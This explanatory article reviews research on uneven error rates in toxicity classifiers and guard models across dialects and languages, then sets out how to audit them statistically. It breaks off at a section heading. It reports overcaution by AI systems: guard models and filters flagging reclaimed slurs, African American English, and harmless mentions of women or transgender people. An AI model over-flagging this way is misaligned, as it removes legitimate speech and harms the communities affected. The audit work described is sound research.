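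Accuracy figures can hide the problem in real systems too. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the 2017 collection was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets and 87.5% accurate on "white-aligned" tweets, whose wording is typical of areas with mostly white residents. But among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. These figures are consistent only if raters had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. Mistakes on the few remaining AAE tweets therefore had little effect on overall accuracy for AAE.

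In the last step, the platform applies a threshold, so sentences with different scores can be treated differently. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) gave an open classifier called toxic-bert the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", which scored 0.68. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian", it scored 0.90. A platform that flags sentences scoring above 0.7 would flag only the one about the Muslim man, even though religion is not part of its rule.

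### The size of the gap

Sap and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary posts, using a separate collection of 56 million tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2018 data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 24.6% of being abusive, compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that classifiers are up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive.

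Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps with simpler classifiers trained on five datasets labeled by different kinds of raters. They drew test tweets from 1.1 million by people who wrote mostly in AAE-like language and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned language. The table gives the share of tweets that received selected labels.

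| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | AAE-like tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers in the United States (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
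| Crowdworkers (2018) | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The gap appears even when activists or researchers did the labelling, so careless crowdworkers can't be the only cause. Raters mistaking friendly banter for abuse would not obviously explain the spam figures either. Classifiers may flag any wording that was rare among the ordinary tweets in their training data. In the one exception to the pattern, a classifier trained on the earliest collection labelled slightly more white-aligned tweets racist, although it applied that label to at most 0.3% of either group.

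Ghimire repeated the comparison in November 2025, giving toxic-bert 10,000 tweets that resembled AAE and 10,000 that resembled standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets. But the median score for AAE was only about 0.05, so most of these tweets were in no danger of removal. The gap in the averages came from a minority of AAE tweets with high scores. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless but did not check, so some of the high-scoring ones may have been abusive.

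Ghimire's recent test used an old classifier, toxic-bert, which is built on BERT, an early Google language model. Toxic-bert's makers now recommend a successor that Ghimire didn't test. The result shows that toxic-bert, which is still available to the public, has the old problem, but it is weaker evidence about the systems that large platforms use today.

### Swear words, topics and guessed dialects

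A higher flag rate is evidence of over-flagging only if the two sets of tweets are comparable. Sap and colleagues state that they assumed the average tweet was no more toxic in one dialect than in another. If AAE tweets contain more swear words, a classifier that looks for profanity will flag more of them, even if it treats each word the same for everyone.

Davidson and colleagues compared flagging rates among tweets that contained the same word. A form of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of tweets resembling African American English and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, while "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Among tweets containing either word, the gaps in flagging between the two groups were mostly smaller but did not disappear.

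Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap these two words could explain. The classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels called 10.8 percentage points more of the AAE-like tweets offensive. If it had flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in how often people use them would account for about 3 of those points. Other swear words could account for more of the gap.

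Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of vocabulary more directly. They trained two BERT classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 collections, then replaced swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of tweets the 2017 classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the 2018 classifier, the share labelled abusive fell from 68% to 51%, and the share labelled hateful from 28% to 5%.

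Swear words matter a great deal, especially when a classifier mistakes them for hate. But nearly two thirds of the tweets reworded to remove them still counted as offensive, including "Nah you my man bruh", in which "man" replaced the n-word. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, so the true effect of vocabulary could be larger than measured.

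Flag rates barely changed when tweets contained one of four kinds of African American English (AAE) grammar, including the habitual "be" in "he be working" and double negatives such as "can't nobody". The 2017 classifier called 28.5% of all 50,000 AAE tweets offensive, compared with 25.4% to 28.7% of those with each kind of grammar.

The study does not show that classifiers ignore AAE grammar. It compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, using a simple list of phrases to identify which contained a given feature. Many tweets without a listed phrase probably had other AAE features, and only 138 tweets fell into the category that included double negatives. A better test would compare versions of the same sentence with and without a feature, as Harris and colleagues recommend for future work.

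In the 2017 collection, "offensive" meant rude language that falls short of hate, so raters could reasonably apply it to a tweet containing "ass". A tweet's resemblance to AAE had almost no correlation with the "hate speech" label in that collection (−0.06), although the correlation was 0.14 in the 2018 one. Much of the harm therefore depends on what a platform does with the "offensive" label. If a friendly message contains strong language, a warning about the language might be accurate, but removing the message as abuse would punish its author unfairly.

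Another possible explanation is that people who write in different dialects talk about different things, and that raters find some subjects more abusive than others. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the 2018 collection by topic and found that some topics were both unusually common in AAE and unusually likely to be labeled "abusive". Comparing tweets on the same topic would help separate the effects of topic and dialect, but it could hide some of the bias if raters consider a subject abusive because they associate it with Black speakers.

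The dialect labels are uncertain. Sap, Davidson, Harris and Ghimire all relied on the same earlier work, which used tweets' locations and census data to learn which words were typical of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. This method can mislabel individual tweets. One of the AAE examples in Ghimire's data reads only "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head". Harris and colleagues also warn that people who aren't Black may be imitating the dialect, often incorrectly. Because the four studies share this method, an error in it could affect them all, so they don't independently confirm one another.

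Choosing only the tweets that most resemble African American English may also exaggerate the gap, because the software recognises a dialect by its vocabulary, and some of that vocabulary is profane. Sap and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The classifiers rated tweets by African Americans as 20.0% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people.

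That is a ratio of about 1.5, compared with about 2 for the guessed dialects. A smaller ratio is unsurprising because many African Americans use AAE only some of the time or not at all. The 1.5 ratio is also the best evidence that faulty dialect labels did not create the gap. But nobody judged the tweets independently, so we don't know how much of the remaining difference is error.

### Reclaimed slurs and playful insults

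*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. According to the American non-profit LGBT Tech, the study found that Perspective rated drag queens' posts on Twitter as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Comparing a system's scores for drag queens and white nationalists doesn't measure its error rate. A system that measures rudeness could correctly score a drag queen who calls a friend a bitch above a white nationalist who argues politely for expelling a minority, and still be useless for finding hate. A platform that used it for that purpose would act against the drag queen first.

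Hate speech detectors have more trouble with reclaimed slurs than with ordinary swearing. *HateCheck* (2020) used short test sentences to find specific weaknesses in two BERT classifiers, Perspective and a commercial system called SiftNinja. The four systems correctly judged 98% to 100% of the sentences with harmless profanity, but only 18.5% to 39.5% of those with reclaimed slurs. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on the slurs.

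Two differences between the studies may explain why classifiers handled profanity well in *HateCheck* but were strongly influenced by swear words in the study by Harris and colleagues. *HateCheck* tested only whether classifiers could tell if a sentence was hateful, while most of the swearing in the Harris study fell into the milder categories "offensive" and "abusive". *HateCheck* also used short, clear examples, which are easier to judge than real tweets full of abbreviations and private jokes.

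Replacing older classifiers with language models didn't immediately solve the problem. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar, who found that language models routinely treated speech by queer and non-binary people as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs.

For their 2026 audit, Chance and Chang used 300 English posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the f-slur and "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and in about 59% of posts a majority considered the use reclaimed. Chance and Chang then compared these judgements with those of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

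Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for "bitch". For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, sampling error could shift a score by roughly 0.2 either way, so the negative scores are hard to distinguish from chance, though they are still far below the level a moderator would want.

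A system that labeled every post as reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that figure, and only after the auditors added definitions to the prompt.

The most extreme result came from WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI. It flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and almost every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. WildGuard is mainly meant to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, but the auditors gave it social media posts and counted the label "harmful request" as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The result is weak evidence of how WildGuard performs on chatbot requests, but a forum that used it to screen posts would have flagged all the reclaimed slurs in this sample.

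The human raters and the models also had different instructions. The raters had to suppose that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, but the basic prompt for the models did not include this instruction. A model could therefore treat a post as an attack by an outsider while the raters took it as a joke between friends. Some of the low agreement may come from this difference rather than from poor understanding of the language.

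Chance and Chang tried to improve the models' decisions by adding definitions to the prompt. They defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. They also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, so any improvement could have come from the definitions, the assumption or both.

The changes helped GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation system and Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat, another general-purpose model, worse. The definitions could not affect Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, which have fixed policies. Gemma 2's F1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, a large relative gain but still a poor result. F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed.

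For ShieldGemma, the auditors instead added a sentence to the policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because both fell, raising the threshold could have produced much of the same benefit, though it would also let more real abuse through. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the added sentence also helped the model slightly in telling the two apart.

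The models' explanations mentioned details such as emoji, affection between friends or a sexual insult when the prompt had no definitions. When it included definitions, they repeated its vocabulary for both kinds of verdict. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt with definitions, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. A moderator who reads such an explanation might think the model has applied the policy carefully when it has only repeated the policy's wording.

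Chance and Chang tried only one set of definitions. They didn't give the models examples from each community or information about the writer, and either might work better. Just over half of the posts came from existing research datasets instead of directly from Twitter, so they may not resemble what a platform normally receives. Most of the systems date from 2024. The audit is good evidence against assuming that a language model interprets reclaimed slurs correctly, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

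### Flagging the mention of a group

A system can also flag text because it names a group, even when the text contains no dialect or slur. This affects people talking about their own lives. It can also affect AI assistants, because developers often filter web pages before training language models on them, and an overcautious filter can remove harmless writing about a group.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters and three guard models in June 2026. The test sentences mentioned gender or regional origin and came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences with transgender terms and 21.5% of those with cisgender terms. It flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The other two guard models, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, also flagged mentions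 of women and transgender people more often.

All these percentages come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates for ordinary web pages would be much lower. Subject matter may also explain much of the differences. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, matched 76.8% of the sentences with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms. Some matches could be harmless discussions of sex education, and others pornography.

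The same problem affects the study's largest gap. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% of those mentioning people from other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained terms from the list of sexual vocabulary, so the model may have flagged them for sexual content rather than for the region.

To check whether the systems were right, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a description of film characters that mentioned an African-American drag queen.

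These figures do not mean that nine in ten removals on a social network are mistakes, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and at least one system must be wrong about each of those. The students also weighed the harm of deleting a document against the harm of keeping it, which is a more lenient test than most platforms apply. For example, a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad was marked for keeping on the grounds that removing it would make sex workers less visible. Two students also can't represent the range of opinion about such material, and these two disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

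The study supports the idea that guard models still rely heavily on particular words. Their decisions matched the sexual vocabulary list moderately well, with agreement between 0.25 and 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because sexual content often contains sexual words.

### Dialects other than African American English

Far less is known about whether moderation systems misjudge other dialects. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025), one of the broadest studies of this question, tested GPT-4.1 and four smaller language models on 60 language varieties in 10 groups, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English and Finnish. Each model rated sentences on a scale from 1 (neutral or factual statements) to 5 (incitement to violence or severe hate speech).

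Translation software turned standard English sentences into other languages and some of their dialects, while other programs applied grammar and spelling rules to produce versions in English and Finnish dialects. Because every version was meant to have the same meaning, a change in a model's rating should reflect the language or dialect. This avoids some of the problems with comparing tweets on different topics by different people.

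The researchers measured how far each dialect's rating was from that of the standard variety in the same group. They divided the typical difference by 4, the largest possible on the five-point scale, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 100% means that a model gave every dialect the same rating as the standard variety in its group. GPT-4.1 scored 90.8%, a typical difference of about 0.4 points. The lowest score was 83.1%, or about 0.7 points.

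Those differences are large enough to move some borderline posts across a threshold. The scores don't show whether the ratings rose or fell, so they can't be used to distinguish over-flagging from under-protection. The models differed much more from human raters, typically by 1.3 to 1.7 points by the same calculation.

In a separate comparison between English and the other language groups, models that had rated an English sentence 4 or 5 lowered the rating in about half the cases when the language changed, most often in Kurdish and in Sotho, a group of languages from southern Africa. GPT-4.1 usually raised its rating for fewer than 10% of the sentences it had rated harmless in English. Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba, did so for up to 59% of such sentences in Sotho.

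Qwen therefore missed abuse in Sotho and also rated harmless sentences as abusive, and a different threshold for Sotho could not fix both errors. Some of the change is probably statistical, because sentences that a model rates very high or very low tend to move towards the middle when it rates them again in any less familiar form. But that effect can't easily explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen differed so much on the harmless sentences.

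Translation could also have changed how offensive the sentences were. In a small check, two bilingual people rated 100 English sentences and 100 Bengali ones, without seeing both versions of any sentence. Their average ratings were 2.51 for English and 2.46 for Bengali, so translation into Bengali seems to have preserved toxicity fairly well. Faisal and colleagues did not report a similar human check for Sotho or Kurdish, where the largest changes occurred.

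The bigger weakness is that almost none of the material came from real speakers. The exception was a set of Bengali sentences that one person from Dhaka rephrased aloud in a casual style. Software that changes grammar and spelling is unlikely to add the swear words, nicknames and in-jokes that make local speech hard to judge. For example, it wouldn't turn a neutral Spanish sentence into one that uses *coger* in its Argentine sense. The study may therefore understate how badly models handle what people in a region actually write.

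Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, but they compared whole languages rather than the dialects within them. The research on African American English (AAE) gives a moderator in Glasgow or Casablanca good reason to suspect that harmless local posts are being removed. It doesn't provide an error rate for Scottish English or Moroccan Arabic, and the figure for AAE would be a poor substitute because the vocabulary, raters and training data all differ.

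## Auditing a system for uneven errors between dialects

An audit measures how often a filter misjudges a dialect such as Scottish English. Auditors agree on the correct treatment of a set of messages, run them through the filter and compare its mistakes across dialects.

Sabadin and colleagues set out a protocol for audits of this kind, but they have a commercial interest in the subject. One founded and runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, another co-founded it, and the third advises it. They argue that moderation should depend on what a message does, whatever words it uses, and Tuteliq works on systems of that type. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and someone who rejects their argument can still use the protocol.

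### Writing the test messages

Native speakers of each dialect should write the test messages, or at least check them, because software that converts standard sentences may produce text no local person would type. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) sorts earlier test collections by where their text came from. Some start with sentences by speakers of African American English (AAE) and add standard English versions. Others start with standard English and derive the AAE from it, which produces text that doesn't occur naturally, even when AAE speakers do the rewriting. In Glasgow, it is safer to collect local messages first and then ask for standard equivalents.

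An audit's result can depend on where its test text comes from. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on offensive or harmful requests in Bangla. Most requests came from datasets translated or adapted from English, and the models handled 68% to 83% of these appropriately, depending on the dataset. They did so for 54% of the requests written in Bangla from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Most of the requests in this group were severe, but the models handled about 80% of all severe requests appropriately, so severity doesn't explain the drop. Local subject matter, such as an informal way of sending money called *hundi*, may explain part of it.

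An audit needs to pair each harmful message with a harmless one that shares as many of its words as possible. The HateCheck suite, for example, contains both "What is it with you fucking women?" and "That's a great fucking idea." A Glasgow pair might use "cunt", which can be an insult or, in "he's a good cunt", a compliment.

Some harmful test messages should contain no rude words, so that a filter can't pass by spotting vocabulary. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. Testers have to supply the sender, the recipient and the earlier conversation for each case. A system that accepts only the text will treat both cases alike.

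The messages should also reflect how people mix languages and alphabets. Kabir and colleagues prepared 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla with another language, and ran three guard models on them. The models included PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages.

| Guard model | Unsafe prompts missed, Bangla script | Unsafe prompts missed, Latin letters | Harmless prompts flagged, Bangla script | Harmless prompts flagged, Latin letters |
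|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

IndicGuard missed twice as many unsafe prompts when they were written in Latin letters, but it flagged fewer harmless ones, so a report on false positives alone would have shown an improvement. Replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones raised the miss rates by less than three percentage points. Software produced both kinds of text, and nobody checked the results by hand. Bangla has no standard spelling in Latin letters, so text from real users could cause more errors or fewer.

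### Recording who labelled what

For every message, the audit file should show who wrote it, who labelled it, how those people are connected to the community and how they settled disagreements. An audit counts errors against these labels, which can be unreliable. When native speakers labelled the French version of HateCheck, they marked as hateful 55% of the sentences written to resemble hate speech but be harmless. A filter that flags one of those sentences is counted as wrong, even though many French speakers would agree with it.

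*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing error rates between groups also assumes that the test messages are equally difficult. If the Glasgow set contains more borderline jokes than the London set, the filter will look unfair to Glasgow even if it treats the two dialects alike. To check, auditors can have other native speakers label the messages without seeing the answer key. If these speakers make more mistakes in one dialect, that suggests its set is harder or its answer key is less reliable.

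Testers should keep the messages away from anyone who trains the system, and replace some of them regularly as slang changes.

### Measuring both errors in each dialect

The audit should use the same threshold as the platform. For each dialect, it should report the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the number of messages each rate is based on. Either rate alone can mislead. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements in which the hate is mostly implicit. Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

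AUC measures how well a system ranks hateful statements above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, so it helps show whether a different threshold would solve the problem. Perspective ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements. Google's Natural Language API had an AUC of 0.65, too low for any threshold to make it reliable.

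Sabadin and colleagues judge an AUC by comparing it with the balanced accuracy of native speakers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful messages a person catches and the share of harmless ones they let through. Someone who catches 90% of the harmful messages and lets through 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.85. The two measures are comparable because AUC equals balanced accuracy when a system gives only yes-or-no answers.

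AUC within one dialect can't detect a uniform shift in scores, such as the one in the invented system that rates everything in a second dialect one step too high. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes calculating AUC across groups. In the invented system, harmful messages in the first dialect outrank harmless ones in the second only 70% of the time, counting ties as half. The drop from 0.85 within each dialect to 0.70 across the two reveals the shift.

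If every message exists in two dialects, auditors can also compare the verdicts pair by pair. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects. One open filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful prompts, catching 30.0% of them in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

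Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the verdict changed. If dialect made no difference, a change from "allowed" to "flagged" would be about as common as the reverse.

A filter might also flag any unusual spelling, whether or not it is dialect. To check, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, by a language model's measure of similarity. In the most extreme case, dialect raised the flag rate by 28 points more than typos did. The test is weakened by unconvincing dialect text. One AAE prompt includes "soft light comin' through da window", which reads more like an imitation of AAE than something a person would type into an image generator.

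### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested their protocol on a word list, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. The test messages came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose cases native speakers wrote or checked. In each language, about 140 hateful statements contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The harmless messages that could be mistaken for hate included ordinary swearing, mentions of minorities and people quoting hate to condemn it.

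In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. The shortfall ranged from 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where people disagreed most with the answer key. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

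| | English | French | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | 26.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | 8.6% | 12.1% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard: harmless flagged | 60.7% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| PolyGuard: hateful missed | 0.7% | 5.0% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| PolyGuard: AUC | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
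| Native speakers: balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the other two. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, they stayed near chance. Native speakers could separate the messages well in both languages, so the task was possible. Anyone choosing a guard model by its average score would therefore have missed that Arabic and Hindi speakers gained almost nothing.

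Romanised Hindi also shows how a low false-positive rate can hide a failure to detect abuse. Both models flagged fewer harmless messages in it than in any other language, but they also missed more hate. The word list flagged none of the harmless messages and missed all of the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script.

The guard models were designed to judge requests to a language model, and using them for a different task may explain some of the errors, particularly PolyGuard's flagging of most harmless messages. This explains the trouble with romanised text less convincingly, because PolyGuard also did much worse on romanised Bangla when Kabir and colleagues tested it on requests.

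The test compared whole languages instead of dialects. It also relied on HateCheck, which has been public since 2021. If developers trained any of these systems on HateCheck, the results make those systems look more accurate than they are.

### Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages in each of ten dialects, and testers try 100 messages per dialect. The measured rates will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so testers should expect a gap of about 9 points between them even when the filter's true error rate is the same for every dialect.

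Sabadin and colleagues simulated this gap, in percentage points, for different sizes of audit. The true error rate was 10% throughout.

| Dialects compared | 50 messages each | 100 messages each | 200 messages each | 400 messages each | 800 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

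If the usual error rate is 10%, an audit needs about 200 messages per dialect for an 80% chance of detecting one dialect whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800. The audit needs that many harmless messages and that many harmful ones, so ten dialects require 4,000 messages to detect a 10-point gap and 16,000 to detect a 5-point gap. Measuring error rates near 50% with the same precision takes nearly three times as many messages, because those rates vary more by chance.

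The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. HateCheck produces many of its messages by putting different group names into the same template, so the 140 or so hateful statements in each language come from only about 20 templates. As a result, the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent messages, roughly as if the test had a third as many messages. Adding new sentences therefore helps more than adding variants of existing ones.

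Each error rate should come with a range. If a filter flags 20 of 200 harmless messages, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be somewhat lower or higher. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of messages and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

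Here the range is (0.1096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192, or about 6.6% to 14.9%. The formula also works when a filter makes no mistakes. For 0 flags in 200 messages, it gives an upper limit of 1.9%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives a range of zero to zero.

A permutation test shows whether the gap in flag rates between dialects is larger than chance would produce. The auditor pools all the results, each marked "flagged" or "not flagged", and randomly divides them into groups the same sizes as the original dialect groups, then records the gap between the highest and lowest flag rates. After thousands of repetitions, the average gap shows what to expect if dialect made no difference. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the real one. When messages come from templates, all the results from one template have to move together.

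For the larger Qwen3Guard, the rates of missed hate in romanised Hindi and English differed by 68.6 percentage points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles produced a gap that large. The model's gap in false positive rates was 11.2 points, slightly below the 11.6 expected by chance, so there is no good evidence that it over-flags some of these languages more than others.

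The same test weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Sabadin and colleagues argue that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers both by flagging harmless text and by missing hate, partly because its false-positive rate was highest in Arabic. But the largest gap between languages in PolyGuard's false-positive rates was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The evidence that it misses more hate in Arabic than in English is much stronger.

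Another common method, the bootstrap, works poorly here. It repeatedly draws new samples from each dialect's results and recalculates the gap to produce a range. But a gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, and chance pushes it upwards. In simulations with ten dialects, the range never included a true gap of zero. It included a true gap of 10 points in only 64% to 76% of runs, when it should have done so in 95%.

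*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that many other common measures of disparity are also statistically biased, which can mislead especially when some groups are small. The paper proposes a corrected estimate of how much performance varies across all groups. After the correction, differences in one real dataset were no longer statistically significant.

### Comparisons after Perspective API closes

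Many earlier audits, including HateCheck and the study of drag queens' posts, tested Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to check those audits by rerunning them on Perspective, or use it to score a newly written Glaswegian sentence.

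Comparisons over time were already difficult because Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without publishing version numbers, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two audits of Perspective from different years may therefore have tested quite different models, even if both used the same messages and threshold.

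Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues preserved a baseline by collecting Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Their archive covers HateCheck, the 2017 tweet collection that Sap and colleagues examined, and datasets in Chilean Spanish and Austrian German. An auditor can run a new system on the same texts and compare the results. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so the auditor has to get those from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

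The archive shows how Perspective behaved in mid-2026, so it can't confirm how Perspective behaved in 2019. Anyone who wants a baseline for a new dialect test has to score the messages with Perspective before the end of December and record the date and threshold. Only people who already have access can do this, because Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests in February.

A score of 0.7 from Perspective doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from its replacement. Perspective's scores are not calibrated to the share of real messages that are toxic, and their meaning can vary by language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective overstated the toxicity of German text. A fairer comparison sets each tool's threshold so that both flag, say, 5% of harmless messages in the standard dialect, then compares their errors in the other dialect. Long posts need extra care because Perspective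 scored only the first 501 characters.

For new work, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and models with public weights and clear version numbers. Switching to another company's service could recreate the old problem. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change between audits.

### Signs of a bad audit

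The most obvious warning signs in an audit report are a single accuracy figure for all dialects and a table of false positives with no miss rates. A ranking of dialects is also suspect if it leaves out the number of messages and the gap expected by chance. Other people need the date, model version, threshold and any policy prompt to repeat the test. They also need a record of who wrote and labelled the messages to tell whether the filter or the labeller made an apparent error.

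An auditor has to read the test messages to notice that the harmless ones are too easy. In the Bangla test, 576 of the 698 harmless prompts were product complaints that a template had turned into questions for customer service. The six general-purpose models flagged at most 4.3% of the harmless prompts in any version, but that is little evidence that they wouldn't flag friendly swearing in Bangla.

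A developer's own system may also look better than it is if it was trained and tested on prompts from the same sources. Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier on prompts from the same six sources as their test. It missed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts, while the general-purpose models missed 47% on average in Bangla script. The researchers kept translations and duplicates of a prompt from appearing in both training and test data, which is good practice, but the classifier could still have learned to recognise the style of each source, which wouldn't help it on a real forum.

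Some audits test a repair for only one type of error. Suppose a platform raises its threshold because the filter keeps removing Glaswegian jokes. If the follow-up audit contains only jokes, it will show an improvement even if the filter now lets through twice as much abuse aimed at Glaswegians.

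## Setting the threshold for a warning or removal

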